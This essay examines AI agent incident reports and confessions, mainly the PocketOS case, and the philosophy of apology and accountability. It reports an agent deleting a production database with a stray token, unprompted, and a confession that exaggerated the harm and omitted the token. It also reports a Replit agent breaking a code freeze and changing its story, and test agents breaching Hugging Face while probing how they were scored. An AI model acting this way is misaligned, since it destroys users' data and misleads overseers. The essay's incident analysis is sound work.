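Aviation has some of the most settled rules for accident reports. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A final report gives the factual information first, then the analysis, conclusions and any safety recommendations, so someone who rejects the analysis can still use the facts.

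Software engineers write similar documents, called postmortems. Google and many other companies favour a "blameless" version, in which the writers assume that people acted sensibly on what they knew and look for whatever let a sensible action do harm. One reason is that engineers who fear punishment hide details, which hardly applies to an agent with no job to lose. The other is that a team that has found a culprit, whether a person or an agent, tends to stop looking for causes.

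The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident reports* include a modest one on a data catalogue that failed around Easter 2025. The team listed the symptoms, including that every dataset was missing although the software still displayed a count of them. It wrote that the service was "most likely" down for the whole long weekend but that staff restored it about two and a half hours after they noticed. The gap between those periods suggests that the team needed faster alerts, which an apology would not have revealed.

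*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts accident investigation to agents. It starts from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme used in aviation that sorts causes into unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Agents' confessions are almost entirely about unsafe acts.

Ezell and colleagues propose three groups of causes for incidents involving agents. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular job, such as an unclear request or a tool with more power than the task needs. Cognitive errors are failures to notice or understand something, choose well or carry out the choice. They define these errors as observable flaws in what an agent does, without assuming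 a human-like mind behind them. An investigator could therefore record that an agent deleted a volume without checking which one it was, and leave open whether it "guessed".

To tell which factors applied, an investigator needs three kinds of material:

- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model and the harness, with times, including any reasoning trace.
- **System documents:** the exact model version, its settings and a history of recent changes.
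- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and what state the tool was in before and after.

Some of this material may not be kept for long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the developer would store nothing. The user has probably saved a screenshot of the confession, so an investigator who starts late may find the confession but not the developer's logs.

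### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account of the deletion in an X post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened. He says the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, not on its live system.

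The agent found that a credential did not match and decided, without asking, to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do that it needed a token, which identifies a program to a service as a password identifies a person. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The request deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

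Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes in a public message, and that Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the same post he complains that Cooper has not responded publicly, which seems inconsistent with the reply he quotes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

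Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the data's recovery on Sunday. Cooper told ABC News that the recovery took his team only 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Cooper had apparently replied on Friday, and it is unclear why the two were not properly in touch until Sunday. Railway published its own account the following Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer got all of its data back.

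### What the agent admitted

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. He posted what he says is its verbatim reply, but not the exact wording of his question. The agent began with a rule in capitals, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether the volume's ID was shared between environments or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted a second rule, which forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them, and concluded that it had "violated every principle I was given".

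Nobody disputes the agent's main admission, that it deleted a volume without being asked. It is less certain that the agent broke the second rule, because a request to Railway's API is not a git command and the rule as quoted did not forbid it. The agent argued by analogy that deleting a database is far worse than the git commands the rule mentions. Most people would accept the analogy, and a careful employee would have drawn it beforehand. But the agent's account, that it broke a clear rule, leaves out that the quoted ban on destructive commands didn't mention cloud storage. An investigator would want to know this because PocketOS could have added cloud storage to the rule in a minute.

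"Every principle" is also an exaggeration. The agent quoted two rules, and the list at the end of its message mostly repeats what it had already said it did or failed to do.

The agent also called the deletion of a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed the deletion two days later. The agent had slightly better grounds for its claim than Replit's agent had for ruling out a rollback, since Railway's documentation had warned in February that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." By its own account, though, the agent had not read Railway's documentation on volumes.

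The most surprising omission is the token that allowed the agent to act. The text that Crane published as the confession has several sentences about the agent's failure to verify but doesn't mention the token. The agent had no easy way to know that Railway would have delayed the same deletion if a person had ordered it through the dashboard, or that Railway kept copies elsewhere. But it had looked for a token, opened the file and put the token into its command, and all of that was in its context unless the harness had since shortened the session. The agent may have described the token in another message, since Crane learned about it somehow.

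None of the three accounts explains why the agent wrote of deleting a "staging volume" while Abdelwahab says it deleted a production volume. Either staging and production shared one volume, which would be a serious fault in PocketOS's setup, or they had separate volumes and the agent picked the wrong ID. A log of what the agent read before it wrote the request would probably show which happened.

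### Three accounts of the causes

| Cause | The agent's confession | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to delete | It guessed, when it should have asked or found a safer fix | The agent acted entirely on its own initiative | The agent's interpretation of its task drifted |
| Token within reach | Not mentioned | It was in a file unrelated to the task | It was a long-lived token stored on the user's machine |
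| Power of the token | Not mentioned | All Railway tokens have full power, and nothing warned PocketOS of this | It covered the whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious |
| Immediate deletion | Not mentioned | Railway's API asked for no confirmation | An old endpoint (an address that accepts commands) lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay |
| Backups | Not mentioned, but it calls such a deletion irreversible | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies offsite |
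| Cursor's safeguards | It quotes written rules and says it broke them | Cursor advertises protections that did not work | Not discussed |

Crane and Railway disagree most sharply about the tokens. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that "The right scope existed" and listed account, workspace and project tokens, the last of which a customer can limit to a single environment. He is right about environments, since Railway's *Public API Reference* in August 2025 already described project tokens that worked in only one.

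Crane is right that tokens could not be limited to particular operations. A writer for The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software disasters, went through the process of creating a project token and found that it could do anything within its environment. To change the domains of a live service, PocketOS would presumably have needed a token for the production environment, and that token could also have deleted the production volume. A project token was still a more suitable option, because it would have protected PocketOS's other environments and projects, but it probably would not have protected this database.

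Railway's design may also have steered customers towards the most powerful kind of token. According to Railway's *Public API* page, a user gets an account-wide token by selecting "No workspace", a label that doesn't suggest access to everything. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required.

There is less disagreement about the missing delay. Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The Daily WTF doubted this, because most cloud providers treat a valid credential as proof that the caller intends the request. Abdelwahab similarly says that automatic deployment scripts rely on Railway's API to run a command as soon as they send it. Railway instead gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions. That seems sensible, since it leaves the scripts working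 and lets a person undo a mistake. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the company says that the dashboard had already had this delay for some time.

The accounts of the backups are harder to reconcile. Crane inferred from the documentation that Railway stored them inside the volume. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backup records and made the backups look unavailable on screen. He also describes separate offsite copies, which Railway keeps in case it loses a data centre, but he doesn't say which copy his colleagues restored. This matters to customers because the offsite copies may be of little use at a weekend if only Railway's staff can reach them.

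The backups may have mattered as much as the deletion. If Crane had seen a recent backup on Friday afternoon, he could have restored it and lost perhaps an hour of business. PocketOS spent a weekend on three-month-old data because nobody told him a newer copy existed. The confession includes none of this, and most of it was unavailable to the agent.

The largest gap in all three accounts concerns Cursor. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane complains that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. The Daily WTF answers that users, including PocketOS's team, switch such protections off, but it gives no evidence of the team's settings. Its argument relies on Cursor's rules for tools connected through MCP, a standard for connecting outside services to agents.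 The agent instead used curl, a command-line program that sends web requests, so different rules may have applied. Cursor's log could show whether Cursor asked a person to approve the command and, if not, which setting let it run.

### "The agent on the record"

Crane considered the confession strong evidence. He told readers to read it again and called it "the agent on the record, in writing", so he would not have to speculate about how agents fail. He says the rules the agent quoted match both Cursor's published instructions to its model and PocketOS's project rules. If the agent had those rules and sent the request anyway, written instructions were not enough to protect the database, and Crane is right to want limits built into tokens and APIs. This reasoning holds even if the agent was insincere or didn't know its own motives.

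Crane's argument requires that the rules were in the agent's context when it acted. The confession shows only that they were there when the agent wrote it. The context can change between those two points in a long session, as it may have done when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails. The rule files and the log from before the deletion would support Crane's argument better than the confession does.

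Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that a chatbot cannot confess to anything. It asks how anyone who had just seen one play a role in a major mistake could expect it "to accurately apportion fault". The writer would worry, after such a forceful confession, that the mistake was the user's. The Daily WTF argues more broadly that a model names the rules it broke because they are in its context, and that with the right question it would also confess to killing President Kennedy.

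That last claim is a joke and probably false of most current models. The explanation about context helps Crane a little, because it implies that the rules were in the agent's context at some point. Gizmodo's objection is harder to answer. To divide the fault fairly, the agent would have needed information about how Railway's deletions worked, who had left the token in the file and why, and what Cursor's settings were. It had at most a fraction of this, and it wrote as though the decision to delete were the only cause.

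Crane did not accept the agent's division of fault either. He presented the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and criticised Railway more severely than Cursor. His evidence was the command, the documentation and the token's behaviour, all of which he could have cited without the agent's confession. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that his own company's part came up only when a reader challenged him. He replied, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

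### Reports on the Hugging Face incident

The response to a much larger incident was very different. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged, and about 700 agents that had joined the attack. No agent could have produced those figures by rereading its own context. METR also concluded from the agents' reasoning and behaviour during the incident that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers. That is still an inference, but it has a better basis than asking one agent afterwards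 why it had taken part.

An outside body also checked the developer's account, which nobody did for PocketOS. A small company that loses a database for a weekend can't expect an investigation on that scale and doesn't need one. An engineer could go through the session log, Railway's record of the request and the file with the token in a day, and could probably answer most of the open questions from them.

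### Whether anyone had to report the deletion

No AI law seems to have required a report on PocketOS. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

1. a death or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
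3. a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, a deleted company database could plausibly count only as serious harm to property. It is debatable whether data counts as property here, and a loss that a company recovers within two days may not be serious. The general duty to report, in Article 73, did not yet apply in April 2026. It covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit decisions, and would not normally cover a coding assistant. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Anthropic may well be such a provider, but the incident would still have to meet the definition. PocketOS seems to serve American customers, so it would probably be outside the Act's reach anyway.

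An agent's unsupported claim about whether damage is permanent could matter in a more serious case, because the reporting deadline can depend on the answer. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. After 30 hours, Crane still didn't know whether his loss was reversible, and a company in that position could not responsibly rely on its agent to tell it.

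California's SB 53 is narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident" under the law: tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception against its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The loss of three months of car-rental bookings is far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

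Other laws may require a report. Under the EU's general data-protection rules, for instance, the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach that a company may have to report within 72 hours, whether or not an AI agent caused it. But the report concerns the people whose data was lost and may include little about how the agent behaved.

A confession could end up even in a compulsory report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template at first includes only the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the root causes for a final report. A hurried company could answer both by pasting in what its agent wrote. The OECD's proposed framework makes this harder, because it includes a question about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor and has separate categories for human error and overreliance. Someone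 filling it in for PocketOS would at least have to consider the token on the company's computer.

### What the incident databases recorded

Nobody had to report the deletion, so the public record depends largely on databases that collect incidents from other sources. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on news articles, while the OECD's monitor searches the news automatically. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases lack the logs, system details and tool information an investigator needs, so they are better for spotting broad trends than for finding causes.

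The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the correct date, mentions the recovery and labels its list of responsible parties "alleged". It draws on three press reports and links to Crane's post, but its reports don't include Railway's account. A machine classified the incident and recorded the main cause as "AI" and the type of risk as "Lack of capability or robustness". The entry names PocketOS, Crane, Anthropic and the maker of Cursor as developers or deployers, but not Railway. It does list Railway's API, which is not an AI system, among the AI systems involved.

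Two of the three press reports predate the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) called the destruction "irretrievable". Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) repeated as fact Crane's claim that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, which was only partly true. It also dated the deletion to "Friday, April 25", though April 25 was a Saturday. Readers who follow the database's links may therefore get a less accurate picture than they got from its short summary.

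OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is weaker still. Its machine-written summary says that the agent deleted all the backups and caused "significant data loss", but doesn't mention that Railway restored the data. It also reports a 30-hour outage. That number appears to come from Crane's post, where it is the time between the deletion and the writing of the post. PocketOS was already running again by then, on old data, so the outage was shorter than 30 hours. Its recent records were missing for longer, until Sunday.

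These databases also leave out most near misses. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect reports of them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. If the same agent deleted the same volume today, Crane could undo the deletion within 48 hours and would have little reason to post about it. Without the post, there would probably be no news reports and no entry in either database.

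## Whether an AI agent can apologise or be held to account

An incident report can describe what an agent did without deciding whether the agent deserves blame. Agents' confessions combine the description with the blame. When the PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle, it presented itself as the cause of the loss, a wrongdoer, the party that had to answer to Crane and the right target for his anger.

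The claims that an AI agent caused damage, is morally responsible for it, is accountable for it and is to blame for it each need different support. Something causes damage if it is part of the chain of events behind it, as a power cut can be. Moral responsibility requires more. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) summarises the traditional view that people must control their behaviour and know what they are doing to be morally responsible. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Other people assign blame, fairly or unfairly.

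Any of these can occur without the others. A toddler can start a fire without being morally responsible for it. A government minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake by an official she has never met. The developer on Hacker News blamed Claude Code for resets that his own tool had caused.

### Bovens's definition of accountability

The definition of accountability above comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who wanted to find out which European Union officials and bodies really had to answer to anyone. People were using the word for almost any kind of good governance, so Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation, and the forum is the person or body it answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions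 and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

| Element | A coding agent after a deletion | The company behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | It writes a detailed account on request, but may invent its reasons | Its staff can consult the logs and explain their design decisions |
| Being questioned | It answers every message, but a later session may know nothing of the accident | Customers, journalists and courts can question it for years |
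| Being judged | It usually agrees with whatever the user concludes | It can accept the criticism or dispute it |
| Facing consequences | The user can end the session or withdraw its access | It can lose customers and have to pay refunds or damages |

An agent seems to do well on the first three elements, but its readiness to agree is a weakness. A forum tests an explanation by challenging it. If the agent changes its explanation whenever the user challenges it, the user learns little from asking.

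Bovens also requires that the actor be obliged to come forward, whether the obligation is formal, informal or self-imposed. A coding agent replies because the harness passes each message to the model. Calling its instructions to admit mistakes a kind of obligation would stretch the word.

Facing consequences is the hardest part of accountability for an agent to meet. For Bovens, the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely giving information. He chose the milder word "consequences" to include informal ones, such as bad publicity, and even rewards. Lemkin could have stopped using Replit's agent, but the same models would have stayed in use by other customers, and there is no evidence that the agent would have lost anything it valued. Replit faced the consequences instead, offering a refund and having to defend itself in public. Even Replit's accountability was incomplete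 without the postmortem that Masad had promised.

OpenAI's confession training comes closer to what Bovens describes, because the grader's judgement of a confession has consequences for the model. But the grading happens during training, on tests. An agent that deletes a customer's database gets no score for its confession unless the developer later uses the case to train it.

### Smith's categorical apology

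An apology involves more than answering questions. In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith describes the "categorical apology", the most robust and demanding kind. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists twelve features of it. Smith treats them as a benchmark, so an apology that lacks some of them can still mean something. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reduced them to four demands in a later book, *Justice Through Apologies*: give a detailed account, accept blame, provide compensation and do not repeat the offence. The longer list also includes regret.

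The part of an apology that agents do best is the account of what happened. Smith (2017), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies in Criminal Contexts*, advises people who assess offenders' remorse to look for specifics instead of phrases like "I used poor judgment", and to give credit for volunteering evidence early. Claude's unprompted message about the stock-options files meets that standard fairly well. Replit's agent changed its story when Lemkin accused it, and Smith is wary of offenders who change their stories as pressure mounts. He also notes that a full account often includes the offender's motives, and an agent can say little that is reliable about its own.

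An offender can accept blame only for a wrong she has done, and she should say precisely how much of the blame is hers. Smith prefers the term "accepting blame" to "accepting responsibility" because a maintenance worker can take responsibility for cleaning up someone else's mess. Smith might expect an innocent defendant of especially high character to refuse to apologise, even if an apology would reduce her punishment. Many chatbots will apologise for wrongs they haven't done. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by claiming that its earlier advice had cost $130. Copilot said it was sorry and wanted to "help make things right", though it had to ask what the advice had been about.

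The PocketOS agent had a better claim to apologise than Copilot because it had carried out the deletion. But it took all the blame and didn't mention the token that someone had left within its reach. It could have said more precisely that it used that token to delete a volume without checking. Smith warns against shifting blame to others, but he accepts that an apology can implicate them without excusing the speaker.

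Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't deserve blame, because they have no beliefs or intentions and can't make plans or cultivate long-term relationships. Their argument is less convincing for a coding agent, which can write a plan and carry it out over hundreds of steps. The claim about beliefs is also disputable, and their own paper cites the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think language models probably have something belief-like. A safer objection to blaming agents is that nobody has shown that they understand and care about a wrong in the way that would make blame fair. Kureha reports that most philosophers think present-day robots can't be morally responsible, and coding agents are not yet a clear reason to change that view.

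For Smith, regret means believing that one acted wrongly and wishing one could undo it. He tells reviewers not to expect much from "emotional amplifiers" such as "I am so very very deeply sorry", and much of the language in agents' confessions is of that kind. Private regret would not be enough either. Helmreich (2015) argues in *The Apologetic Stance* that nobody can redress a wrong just by feeling guilty about it, and that an apology has to do something for the victim.

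Smith's standard for reform requires the offender never to reoffend. By Lemkin's account, Replit's agent broke the code freeze again within days of confessing that it had violated it. An agent may also have no way to keep a promise. Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots start each conversation without any record of earlier ones, and users may turn memory off for privacy. The promise also never reaches other copies of the model working for other users at the same time. Better behaviour in a later session wouldn't by itself show that the apology expressed a decision to change.

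The remaining element is redress, which Smith says need not be payment. An agent has no money, but it can restore a backup or rewrite lost code. Smith thinks a small sum that a poor prisoner has worked hard to earn can show more contrition than a large cheque from a wealthy offender. An agent makes no comparable sacrifice when it repairs damage, and if the service charges by use, the victim may pay for the repair.

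### Apologies without regret

Companies don't feel regret either, yet people demand and sometimes accept apologies from them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *I Was Wrong* contrasts Smith's view with that of the philosopher Richard Joyce, who holds that sincerity is desirable in an apology but not necessary. Joyce argues that when someone apologises on behalf of an institution, people care more about whether it changes its policies than about the speaker's emotions. Smith distrusts such apologies because guilty individuals can hide behind them, but he doesn't deny that they serve social functions.

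An agent's apology could be useful in the same limited way. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, divides the functions of an apology into affective, regulatory and informative. An apology can, for instance, reassure the victim or reveal how the offender understands what happened. Magnus and colleagues concede that a chatbot's apologies could inform users if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

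An apology from a current AI agent probably means that something has gone wrong, but it is a poor guide to how badly. Replit's agent and the PocketOS agent both used extreme language about losses that turned out to be reversible, and some models admit to faults they don't have.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) separates explanatory apologies, which focus on the facts, the harms and who was at fault, from empathic ones, which focus on regret, emotion and respect for the victim. Claude's first message to Baude was mostly explanatory, and its second was mostly empathic and added no facts. Magnus and colleagues cite research suggesting that users like both explanation and empathy, but users' liking for empathy doesn't make it informative.

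Empathy may also benefit the party that caused the harm. Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, describes a study from the Nottingham School of Economics in which 45% of aggrieved customers withdrew their complaints after an electronic apology, compared with 23% of those offered cash to do so. The researchers thought customers should have recognised the apologies as insincere. An apology can evidently settle a dispute without any regret behind it, sparing a company a payment it would otherwise have to make.

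Kureha's sensible compromise is to let a robot apologise for trivial failures, such as mishearing someone, but not for serious wrongdoing. When the failure is trivial, little harm follows if people credit the robot with responsibility it doesn't have. He thinks Microsoft was right to apologise when its chatbot Tay spread hate speech in 2016. By his test, an agent could apologise for misnaming a file, but the company should apologise for a deleted database if its own failings were serious.

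Reform may not require a change of heart either. An operator can add a rule to the agent's instructions, make it keep notes or narrow its permissions, and the developer can retrain the model. Smith gives some credit for reform under restrictions, such as a rule that keeps sex offenders from living near schools. But he says that good behaviour in prison proves less, because prisoners have few chances to reoffend. Similarly, if an agent can't delete a database, the fact that it hasn't deleted one isn't evidence that it has reformed. Retraining is the better candidate for reform because it changes what the model tends to do when it has the chance to cause damage.

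A few philosophers go further and allow machines a limited moral status. Kureha explains that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without being morally responsible. Daniel Dennett argued in 1997 that a machine could be responsible if it had beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, but he did not think any existing machine qualified. Peter-Paul Verbeek attributes responsibility to people and machines together. Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts might be a small step towards meeting Dennett's condition, but they are far from showing that a model wants to be more careful than it is.

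### Responsibility gaps

If an agent can't deserve blame for a deletion, the people who made or used it might. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes none of them do either. In his example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because responsibility depends on control. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, so neither has enough control to be held morally responsible or liable. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

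In 2016 John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, described a related problem he called the retribution gap. After a serious harm, people often want to find someone who deserves punishment, and compensation doesn't satisfy that wish. A robot is not a fitting target, and the people behind it may not have done anything bad enough to deserve punishment. Danaher feared that the public would look for scapegoats. One possible scapegoat is the human operator, whose position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Danaher also thought the gap might give people a reason to rely less on retribution.

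A lost database rarely provokes the demand for punishment that a death does, though Lemkin did ask the agent to rate the severity of its actions. Confessing doesn't make an agent a fitting target for punishment, even if it can seem to fill Danaher's retribution gap by supplying a culprit that accepts blame.

Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, and that new technology doesn't rule out all of them. Kureha thinks that today's social robots, at least, aren't autonomous enough to create a gap, and that an organisation can accept responsibility even when nobody can identify the individual at fault. Gunkel (2017) groups responses to the problem into three kinds. What he calls instrumentalism 2.0 still treats machines as tools and leaves responsibility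 with people, machine ethics considers giving some of it to the machine, and hybrid responsibility spreads it across both.

The critics seem to be right about most deletions by coding agents. Matthias's argument depends on how precisely someone has to predict an accident to be responsible for it. The owner of an aggressive dog is at fault for leaving the gate open, even without knowing whom it will bite. Similarly, nobody at Replit could have predicted the exact command that its agent would write, but anyone could have foreseen that an agent with access to live data might one day damage it.

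PocketOS is a better example of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. The stray token, Railway's missing delay and Cursor's settings were probably the work of different people. There is plenty of responsibility to assign, but it is difficult to divide among them.

The stock-options project comes closer to a real responsibility gap, because the developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone and may never have considered the junctions. Even so, he had no proper remote copy, and Anthropic could have foreseen that an agent writing its own cleanup scripts would sometimes delete the wrong files. Matthias seems to think the problem is more than unpredictability, since he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

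### An agent with something to lose

Most of these objections concern features that a future agent might have. Suppose a firm that sells booking software runs an agent with a permanent memory of all its sessions, which it can read but not edit. After an accident, an outside reviewer can question the agent and take away some of its permissions. The firm has put $50,000 into an account from which the agent can compensate customers. The agent then deletes a day's bookings.

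The memory lets the reviewer ask the agent in March about a deletion in January and compare the answer with the record. If the agent promises to check every volume before deleting it, it will read that promise in later sessions, and the reviewer can see from the record whether the agent keeps it.

This agent comes close to being accountable on Bovens's definition, because a forum can question and judge it, and it loses permissions afterwards. One could object that losing permissions is no more a consequence for the agent than being fitted with a guard is for a saw. Researchers could give the agent the same tasks many times, warn it in half the runs that it will lose access if it deletes something carelessly, and count how often it checks before deleting. If the warning made it more careful, the arrangement would have some of the effect that accountability has on people, whether or not the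 agent minded losing access.

But an agent that responds to the threat of losing its permissions might also learn to hide details in its confessions, as engineers do when they fear punishment. OpenAI's confession training avoided this problem by scoring confessions separately from answers. An operator who wants both honest reports and real consequences would have to base the consequences on the logs, not the confession.

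The compensation account mainly benefits the customers, who get their money. It adds less to the apology, because the firm supplied the $50,000 and bears the loss. If the agent had earned the money and could otherwise have spent it on its own goals, it would be giving something up by paying, and the payment would be closer to what Smith means by redress.

A further difficulty arises if the firm replaces the model but keeps the old memory, because the memory will contain a promise that the new model did not make. A company remains bound by its promises when its staff change because the law treats it as the same company. The firm could likewise adopt a rule that the memory, permissions and account belong to the agent, whichever model is running. The agent would then be accountable in roughly the way an office or a department is.

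None of this would show that the agent was morally responsible or felt regret. An agent could have memory, permissions and money without the understanding and concern that would make blame fair. A customer who lost bookings could reasonably accept the payment and the new limits and still want to know who at the firm had let the agent delete the bookings.

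## Whether confessions shift blame away from people and companies

A confession could discourage that customer from asking. If the agent has already called the loss entirely its own fault, the firm's decision to let it delete bookings may seem less important. The worry rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. The confession names the agent as the wrongdoer.
2. People who read it accept that the agent is to blame.
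3. The more they blame the agent, the less they blame the people and companies behind it.
4. Confessions therefore make those people and companies less accountable.

No study appears to have shown people an agent's confession and measured whom they blame. But researchers have tested parts of the argument that confessions shift blame, using other AI failures, and public reactions to several deletions give some idea of how people respond to a real confession.

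The famous confessions mostly fit the first premise. The PocketOS agent, for example, blamed itself at length and didn't mention the token. But whom an agent blames may depend on how the user approaches it. For the thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) collected 24 real conversations in which people held a chatbot to account for an error, and concluded that its replies mirror the user's stance. In one, a user complained that ChatGPT kept giving wrong links to a laptop's support page. ChatGPT apologised but added that the link might have changed since it last checked, though it had never checked.

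A user who asks an agent why it deleted a database will get an answer about the agent. If Crane had asked which of his own company's decisions made the deletion possible, the same agent might have given a very different answer.

### Whether people blame the AI at all

In *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) gave 180 people scenarios based on real failures, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas, and asked them to divide responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 7.8% to the AI, 16.9% to the government, 34.8% to the company and 40.5% to the programmer.

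Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Each juror judged two of four cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

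One of the four cases involved lost business data, and 37% of the answers about it put some fault on the AI. Two participants gave reasons that could also apply to PocketOS. One assigned the AI 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. The other assigned it 35% but said that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

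People blamed an AI system much more than its user in an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Fifty people read a story in which a user asks the AI to make money and it decides to hack bank accounts. They rated blame for each separately from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 and the user 45 on average. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts gave the user 87 and the AI 47.

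A coding agent's deletion usually resembles the first version, because the user sets a harmless goal and the agent chooses a destructive way to reach it. But the AI in the story chose to commit a crime, while most deletions look like mistakes. About a quarter of the explanations in the first experiment referred to intent or foresight, so people might judge an accidental deletion less harshly.

These studies got different results partly because they measured responsibility differently. Joo's participants divided a fixed amount of responsibility, while Carro and Lagnado's could give everyone a high score. The first story also included no company to blame.

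Most people seem to hold a company responsible by default. According to Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests*, YouGov asked 18,000 people in 17 markets who was responsible for making sure that a chatbot gave accurate information. Of those asked, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% chose the chatbot's developer, and only 3% chose customers. The question was about a general duty to be accurate, and people might answer differently about a particular deletion.

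Users whose own decisions contributed to a loss have more reason than others to accept an AI agent's confession. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* found that students who used ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors. Joo cites a study by Dong and Bocian in which people similarly held AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

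### Whether blame is shared out or added up

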